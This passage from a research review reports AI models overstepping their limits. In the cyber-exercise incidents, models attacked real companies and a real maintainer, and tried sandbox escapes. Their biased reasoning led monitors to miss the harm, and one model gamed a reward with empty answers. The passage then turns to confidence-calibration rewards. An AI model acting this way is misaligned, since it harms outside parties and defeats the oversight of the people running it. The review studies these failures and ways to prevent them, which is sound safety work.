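Anthropic attributes this to momentum, in which a few turns of the model's own activity override the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. But when the reminder came three turns earlier, the history also showed the model apparently seeing the message and carrying on, which may have suggested that the message did not apply. Or instructions may have less effect the further back they are, whatever comes after them. A test with three neutral turns after the reminder would help to separate these explanations. Whichever is right,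 a limit that a developer states once at the start of a long run may not hold.

Every resampled continuation starts from the transcript before the cut, including any harm the model has already done. The 45% and 90% figures therefore describe a model already partway through a course of action and don't measure how often it would start one.

### A model that investigated and still got it wrong

Mythos 5 hardly examined whether the internet was real, but an unreleased research model of similar ability used roughly 50,000 tokens to test this. The model had reached the internet while looking for its target machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

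Some of the model's evidence did point toward a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. But separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while the model had judged only 31% that way in its chain of thought. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Extra reasoning offered little protection because the same bias affected how the model interpreted each new test.

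The model later recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but when resampled from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when the researchers started its next chain of thought with a statement that the target was real, and never did when the statement said that the internet was simulated. Unlike Mythos 5, this model acted closely in line with its stated conclusion, so the bias in reaching that conclusion caused more of the harm.

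Two further experiments suggest where the bias came from. When the model saw only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it never attacked them, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. In the other experiment, the instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty. Starting from the point where its target had disappeared, the model used the command within four turns every time. Starting from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns in 40% of cases. An acceptable way to stop gave the model much less reason to doubt the evidence, and it worked better before the model had committed to a theory.

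The fourth incident, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, fits this. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but another configuration error had disabled the abort command. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but between those attempts it broke into someone else's system.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

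Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to find the flag on its assigned target, it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its chain of thought, it correctly described the company's website and users as real, but then assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network.

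When Anthropic asked at different points whether this was a real operating company, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time, and when asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when the researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it had none. It could evidently answer this question correctly when asked, but in replays of key moments, its chain of thought questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of cases.

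Resampling confirmed that permission was the assumption that mattered:

| Edit to the transcript | Continuations that engaged the real site |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | about 67% |
| Banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | about 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The edits tested on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were not equivalent, so the results don't show that only Opus 4.7 responds to evidence. The certificates that failed to stop Mythos 5 were clues it had to interpret, whereas the banner that mostly stopped Opus 4.7 was an explicit prohibition. Mythos 5 also mostly stopped when a message was that explicit. The models differ more clearly in their chains of thought. Mythos 5's included the decisive question and an argument explaining it away, while Opus 4.7's never reached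 the question. A reader looking for strained arguments might catch Mythos 5's failure but would find little to flag in Opus 4.7's.

### How far the interpretation holds

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the models had not written down, using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool's description contained signs that the environment was real. But the descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

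Language models did most of the scoring, and the researchers could not check all of it by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort an absolute rate, such as the 1% of actions that Mythos 5 labeled as real. It distorts comparisons between conditions less, because the same grader scores all of them. The effect of a recent reminder is therefore better supported than any absolute rate.

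An outside group reached similar conclusions about a different incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and described that person as a simulated persona.

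Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited Mythos 5's summary of its own work just before the attack. They inserted up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four clarifications, the model was more likely than not to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

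They also listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, found in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a configuration file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have these files too. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. This argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

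All the invalid reasons pointed toward a simulation rather than a real person, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the maintainer was real, so there were valid arguments for that conclusion and only bad ones for a simulation. A fair test would also need a case with a simulated maintainer. Their comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did on the same question, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

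### Persistence in other models

OpenAI has published notices about incidents in which its agents acted outside their tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and five Anthropic models in 100 simulated exercises. Each model started from a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers measured how often it then delivered malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
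|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is limited evidence of restraint. Its chain of thought mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason for not attacking, and a more capable model may overcome those obstacles and attack. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly gave practical obstacles when they held back. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, yet they attacked more often overall.

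GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, though the attacks still violated its instructions. The newer Claude models' low rates are hard to interpret because these models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. Their low rates may reflect better judgment or better recognition of tests.

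METR, an independent evaluation organization, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, but does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the risk report itself.

### Looking for the cause in training

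Outcome rewards can encourage biased reasoning, because a model gets no reward for admitting that a task is impossible but can still pass the check by getting around the obstacle. When it does, training reinforces both the workaround and the reasoning used to justify it. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that training may favor conclusions that help complete tasks, whether or not the evidence supports them, but they had no access to the training data.

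Anthropic did have access and found no single root cause. It used classifiers to search for training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. The classifiers flagged about 2% to 4% of episodes across five models. In the flagged episodes of Mythos 5, the most common argument (42.1%) was that the tests would not check for the violation. The argument "this isn't real" accounted for only 0.5%.

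A narrower search found more specific precursors. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that ruled out the intended solution. In one case, the model was trying to buy a ticket without a card of its own, and it used a colleague's on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, which was true. A model trained largely in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, and to use that assumption as an excuse.

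Rates of biased reasoning did not rise during training, so Anthropic thinks its environments do not directly encourage it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the classifiers can only detect bias that the model writes down. The rates also match later behavior poorly. Late in training, Opus 5 used the simulation excuse in certain computer-use tasks more often than Mythos 5 did (0.21% versus 0.14%), but Opus 5 behaved much better in the simulated exercises.

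### Tasks that reward accepting a block

One remedy is to train models on tasks where giving up is the right answer. Anthropic modifies existing training tasks so that a legitimate obstacle, such as a missing permission, makes them impossible. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle, so it has less to gain from deciding that the obstacle doesn't apply. The reward depends on the model's actions, so nobody has to grade its chain of thought. Grading the chain of thought could teach the model to hide its reasons.

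The risk is that the model learns to give up too easily. Suppose it cannot tell whether a task is possible. Let p be the probability that it is, and s the model's chance of success if so. With a reward of 1 for solving a possible task and 1 for stopping at an impossible one, the expected rewards are:

continuing = p · s

stopping = 1 − p

If p is 0.6 and s is 0.5, continuing is worth 0.30 and stopping 0.40. The model would learn to abandon a task that is more likely than not to be possible. A developer can reduce this effect by rewarding stopping less or by including fewer impossible tasks. It is probably better to use obstacles that the model can verify, so that a model that checks will know whether the task is possible. A model can also rationalize giving up. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model had made up an excuse to stop.

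Worries of this kind affected which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic trained two versions, the first with early forms of a few such environments. There was weak evidence that these environments made the model lazier and little evidence yet that they helped. Anthropic trained the second version without them and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. This version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now considers removing the environments a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

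For a more direct comparison, the company later trained a branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. It compared this branch with the released model, which came from the same checkpoint, in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. A model graded the bias from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean bias score | Median |
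|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | about 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | about 2.8 | 2 |
| Released model | about 4.1 | 4 |

This is the best evidence in the assessment that training can reduce biased reasoning, because the two branches share all their earlier training. The branch with the extra environments improved by 2.4 points and the released model by 1.1, so those environments may account for a little over half of the branch's gain. But the comparison covers only one pair of training runs and 12 scenarios. It also tests the alignment environments together, so it does not show how much the impossible tasks contributed. Nor does it show whether the branch gave up more often on hard but possible work.

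More recent models score even lower. The table shows the mean bias scores alongside results from two other simulated tests by Anthropic. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. The other was a set of ordinary software and data tasks that the model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Mean bias score | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
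|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.5–4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.5–4.7 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4.1 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 has a slightly better bias score than Opus 4.7 but took severely harmful actions almost four times as often, so the bias score alone is a poor predictor of harm. How a model acts on a biased conclusion also depends on how reckless it is, and probably on how well it can carry out an attack. The decline in bias scores has not been steady either. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, averaged about 2.4.

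In the exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behavior, so the 31% and 33% figures are not estimates for ordinary use. AISI found that these models recognize tests more often, which could explain some of their improvement on all three measures.

Until training is more reliable, developers also depend on monitors, and biased reasoning can mislead those too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. Given the same actions without the chain of thought, it flagged about half. Hiding the reasoning would not always help, though. With the unreleased research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning.

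### Training on good reasons

Rewarding a model for accepting a block teaches it what to do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked whether teaching the reasons helps more. They put models in fictional dilemmas where the models could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases on average.

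The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with added instructions that encouraged the assistant to think through its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant's final choice was acceptable in both sets, but the new responses more often explained the reasons for it. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, or to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

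A set of quite different examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as the largest of these. It contained 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each response to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment test, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of the dilemmas could lower the measured rate without improving the model's behavior elsewhere.

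These results concern explanations in the visible response. The researchers switched off extended thinking in all of these datasets, so the experiments do not directly show what the same training would do to a long chain of thought. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, they do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

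This training also does not fully address what went wrong with Mythos 5. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5, which presumably includes Mythos 5. The model stated that attacking the real PyPI would be wrong, but then avoided that principle by making a factual error. Better ethical reasoning would not have helped much at that step, because the model needed to draw the right conclusion about certificates and web pages. Examples that teach a model to weigh evidence fairly when the honest answer would end its task might address this more directly, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test any.

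## Confidence after long reasoning, and rewards that calibrate it

One case cannot show whether a stated probability was a good one. If a model gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, the model may have been biased or merely unlucky. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

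Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct. This leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends the idea to answers with different confidence levels. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

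Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If the same model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of them are correct, the second bin has no gap and the ECE is 10 points, or 0.10.

A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time can reach an ECE of zero by saying "70%" after every answer, which tells the user nothing about which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which shows how well the stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared error that He and colleagues used for forecasts, covers both aspects. Here are three ways to state confidence in 100 answers of which 70 are correct:

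| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 correct), 50% on the other 50 (25 correct) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

### Conflicting results on longer reasoning

Studies disagree on whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its reasoning budget grew. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper reasoning raised the calibration error on questions that models answered wrongly. But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less overconfident with long reasoning on tasks with many solutions. *Confidence Calibration in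 Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found that stated confidence tracked accuracy much better in reasoning models than in other models.

These studies measured different things:

| Study | What the confidence was about | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | How sure experts are of a scientific statement | One model at many reasoning budgets |
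| Mei and colleagues | Whether the model's answer is correct | Two models at three levels of effort |
| Guan and colleagues | The model's list of solutions | Models with and without long reasoning |
| Michael and colleagues | Whether a guess falls within a given range | Five reasoning models and six others |

Lacombe and colleagues had Gemini guess the confidence labels (low, medium, high or very high) of 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared Gemini's average with that of the reports. Gemini's ratings were 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second dataset, about how firmly scientists have linked various substances to cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

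These numbers are Gemini's ratings of how strong the scientific evidence is. Gemini could overrate the evidence for a statement while being quite unsure of its rating, and the experiment would not show that uncertainty. The increases also occurred within a few hundred tokens, a short chain of thought. Accuracy on the climate statements fell from 41.7% without reasoning to 35.7% at 768 tokens, but returned to 41.7% with the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens.

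Mei and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers. They varied the depth of reasoning for two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Averaged over five benchmarks, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although they write in the abstract that it makes models more overconfident. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

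The result for wrong answers comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because the questions were selected to have zero accuracy, their ECE equals the average stated confidence. It would therefore rise even if deeper reasoning raised confidence on all questions, including those where more confidence was warranted. Comparing the rise in confidence on wrong answers with the rise on correct ones would better test whether the models became worse at judging their own answers.

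Guan and colleagues asked models for every solution to problems that have many, such as making a course timetable without conflicts. They compared each model's confidence with the share of solutions it had found. Models without long reasoning usually listed a few solutions and expressed high confidence, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was above 78 points in every model family. Long reasoning reduced ECE by at least 18 points. OpenAI's o4-mini reached single digits, while Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 56. Confidence was also lower when reasoning chains were longer.

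The comparison is imperfect because the instruct and reasoning models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, except for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers ran with thinking on and off. The correct confidence is also ambiguous. A model that has found nine of ten solutions scores 90%, but if it reports its confidence that the list is complete, the correct value is zero.

Michael and colleagues got their result from a test called LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. Its correlation with stated confidence averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. But these are different models, several from different generations, and all were prompted to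 reason step by step, so the experiment does not show what would happen if one model reasoned for longer.

LifeEval also shows how much measured calibration depends on the difficulty of the test. Averaged over all models, confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect. Confidence responds too little to difficulty, so the same model can look overconfident on a hard benchmark and underconfident on an easy one. A model whose accuracy rises with longer reasoning will therefore often look better calibrated even if it is no better at judging its answers.

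One possible explanation for these results is that longer reasoning improves calibration mainly when it gives the model new information about its chances. Finding another timetable proves that the earlier list was incomplete. Working through survival rates gives a probability directly. If a model does not know an obscure fact, further reasoning cannot supply it, but the model can still write more text in favor of its first guess. That would be consistent with the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured. No study has yet tested this explanation by running the same models on all these kinds of task.

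### Newer models and intervals

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though newer ones now exist. The researchers asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each estimate, the model had to give an interval with a 95% probability of containing the true value.

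The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. With more effort, models gave wider intervals, but these did not contain the true value significantly more often.

The models did not answer the same questions at each effort level, so the comparison between levels is flawed. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of questions because it used all 2,000 of its allowed tokens on reasoning. The 44% also cannot be compared with the ECE values above, because it is based on intervals rather than confidence in single answers.

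Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals without training the models. Using 30% of the answers, they measured how far the true values lay from the estimates, relative to the width of the intervals, and widened the remaining intervals accordingly. This method, called conformal prediction, brought most of them close to the intended 95% coverage. It requires questions of the same kind with known answers, and it widens every interval by the same factor, so it doesn't identify which estimates are bad.

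### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

Training could instead teach the model to state better-calibrated confidence. An outcome reward doesn't, because it ignores stated confidence. It also gives no reward for admitting ignorance, so the model does better by guessing, even with a 10% chance of being right. Training may still raise stated confidence as a side effect, because GRPO reinforces every token of a successful rollout, including any confident phrases.

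In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. After training with an outcome reward, the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%.

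The trained model was right 63.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37. The two numbers add up to 1, as expected of a model that always claims certainty. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. On this task, training raised accuracy and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

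### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues propose a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that number. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

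p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form contains the whole argument. The term (q − p)² is zero only if q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. What remains is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 60% chance, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence q | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
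|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The square does change how much the model gains from becoming more accurate. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. With a plain outcome reward, both improvements add 0.10. RLCR therefore gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. This might reduce accuracy somewhat, though the experiments do not isolate the effect.

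### Why the score has to be bounded

Statisticians call a score proper if honest probabilities give the best expected result. Squared error is proper, but it fails as a reward on its own because a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

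The correctness term in RLCR prevents this. Since the squared error can never exceed 1, it cannot outweigh the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The logarithmic score, another proper score, has no such limit. It adds ln(q) to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and both go to minus infinity as the stated confidence approaches the wrong extreme. For a model that honestly states q = p, the expected reward is

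p + p · ln(p) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns 0. The same holds whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A developer could shrink this range to chances below about 2% by multiplying the correctness reward by five, but no finite factor removes it.

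Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct. When trained with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. When trained with the squared error, it made real predictions, 34.4% of which were correct, and had an ECE of 0.02.

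The logarithmic score caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared error. This may be because many HotpotQA answers had more than a 65% chance of being correct, whereas few answers in the toy task could. The model also has to produce the trick by chance during training before reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

### What RLCR changed

The researchers trained one set of models on HotpotQA and another on mathematics, and tested each on its own kind of task and several others. They trained a separate 7B model as a classifier to predict whether the outcome-trained model's answers were right. The table shows whichever of two such classifiers did better on new tasks.

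| Training data and method | Accuracy, familiar tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: outcome reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: untrained model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
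| Mathematics: outcome reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: outcome reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On new tasks it halved the error, but the remaining 21 to 25 points is still large. When the RLCR model answered the same new question several times, it sometimes gave different answers whose confidences added up to more than 1, which is inconsistent if only one can be right. In mathematics, the classifier was also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR, though it requires running a second large model.

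The averages hide differences between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, every method was right about 90% of the time. The outcome-trained model looked well calibrated there only because its confidence, which is always close to 100%, happened to be near its accuracy.

RLCR models also write a passage about what might be wrong with their answer before they state a confidence. Most of the improvement came from training with the new reward rather than from writing this passage. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip it, ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on new tasks. When they told the outcome-trained model to write one, its ECE was still 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on new tasks.

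A simpler remedy is to reward the model for saying that it doesn't know. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model earns more on average by abstaining whenever its chance of success is below 50%. But this reward doesn't train it to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than that of a model trained with the outcome reward.

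Responses from the RLCR-trained model averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, so these experiments provide little evidence about confidence after tens of thousands of tokens. The gains were also smaller with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with the outcome reward and 0.23 with RLCR.

A model's habits before training may limit how much such a reward can teach it. If all rollouts state a confidence of about 95%, GRPO has no lower number to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this narrow starting range as an obstacle and proposes fine-tuning the model first. This fine-tuning teaches the model to state a wide range of confidences, with targets based on how its own rollouts turned out, but does not train it to imitate the reasoning in wrong rollouts. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage to several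 kinds of calibration training improved both calibration and how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR asks only about the answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second number, its confidence that the reasoning was correct. If a is the confidence in the answer, r the confidence in the reasoning, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer chooses, the rewards are

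correct answer: 1 − (1 − a)² − λ₁ · (a − r)²

wrong answer: −a² − λ₂ · r²

The extra term for a correct answer penalizes a difference between the two confidences, and the one for a wrong answer penalizes confidence in the reasoning that led to it. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others:

| Model and method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
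|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: outcome reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B: outcome reward | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B: RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B: RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison and recovered most of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-7B had lost under RLCR. It is less clear that stating a separate confidence in its reasoning makes the model better at judging that reasoning. With the extra reward terms, the model no longer maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. If both weights are 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 0.48 for the answer and 0.29 for the reasoning. Models tend to be overconfident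 on new tasks, so a reward that pushes all confidences down will reduce ECE there, even if the model has learned nothing about its reasoning.

The AUROC helps separate the two explanations because it doesn't change if every confidence falls but their order stays the same. On new tasks, it was 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B with either method, so the lower ECE probably came from lower confidence overall. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.66 to 0.69 on new tasks and from 0.76 to 0.83 in mathematics, so that model's confidence did become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

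When Lee and Lee tested the two extra terms separately on Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty on wrong answers reduced ECE on new tasks from 0.20 to 0.15. The term for correct answers raised accuracy from 46.0% to 47.5% but did not reduce ECE, which was 0.21. The reward does not check the reasoning itself. Lee and Lee report that confidence in the reasoning came to match its quality better, but a language model judged that quality, and they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

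### Learning from wrong solutions

Models can be trained for calibration without reinforcement learning. A common method called STaR has a model attempt many problems, fine-tunes it on its correct solutions, and repeats the process. STaR discards the wrong solutions, so the model never sees its own failures labeled as failures. *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses those wrong solutions to train calibration.

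1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. Correct solutions become examples for learning to solve problems, as in STaR.
3. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes an example for a second task. The model sees the solution with the question of whether the answer is correct, and learns to reply "yes" or "no".
4. The researchers mix both sets, fine-tune the model and start again, for three rounds in total.

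The confidence is then the probability the model gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Fine-tuning on such labels amounts to using a logarithmic score. The model cannot exploit the loophole in that score by answering wrongly on purpose, because the solutions already exist when it learns to judge them.

Results on MATH, a set of competition problems that also supplied the training data, depended on the size of the model:

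| Model | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, EpiCaR | ECE, untrained | ECE, STaR | ECE, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 14.4% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 38.2% | 42.3% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 43.2% | 43.5% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 49.5% | 49.8% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

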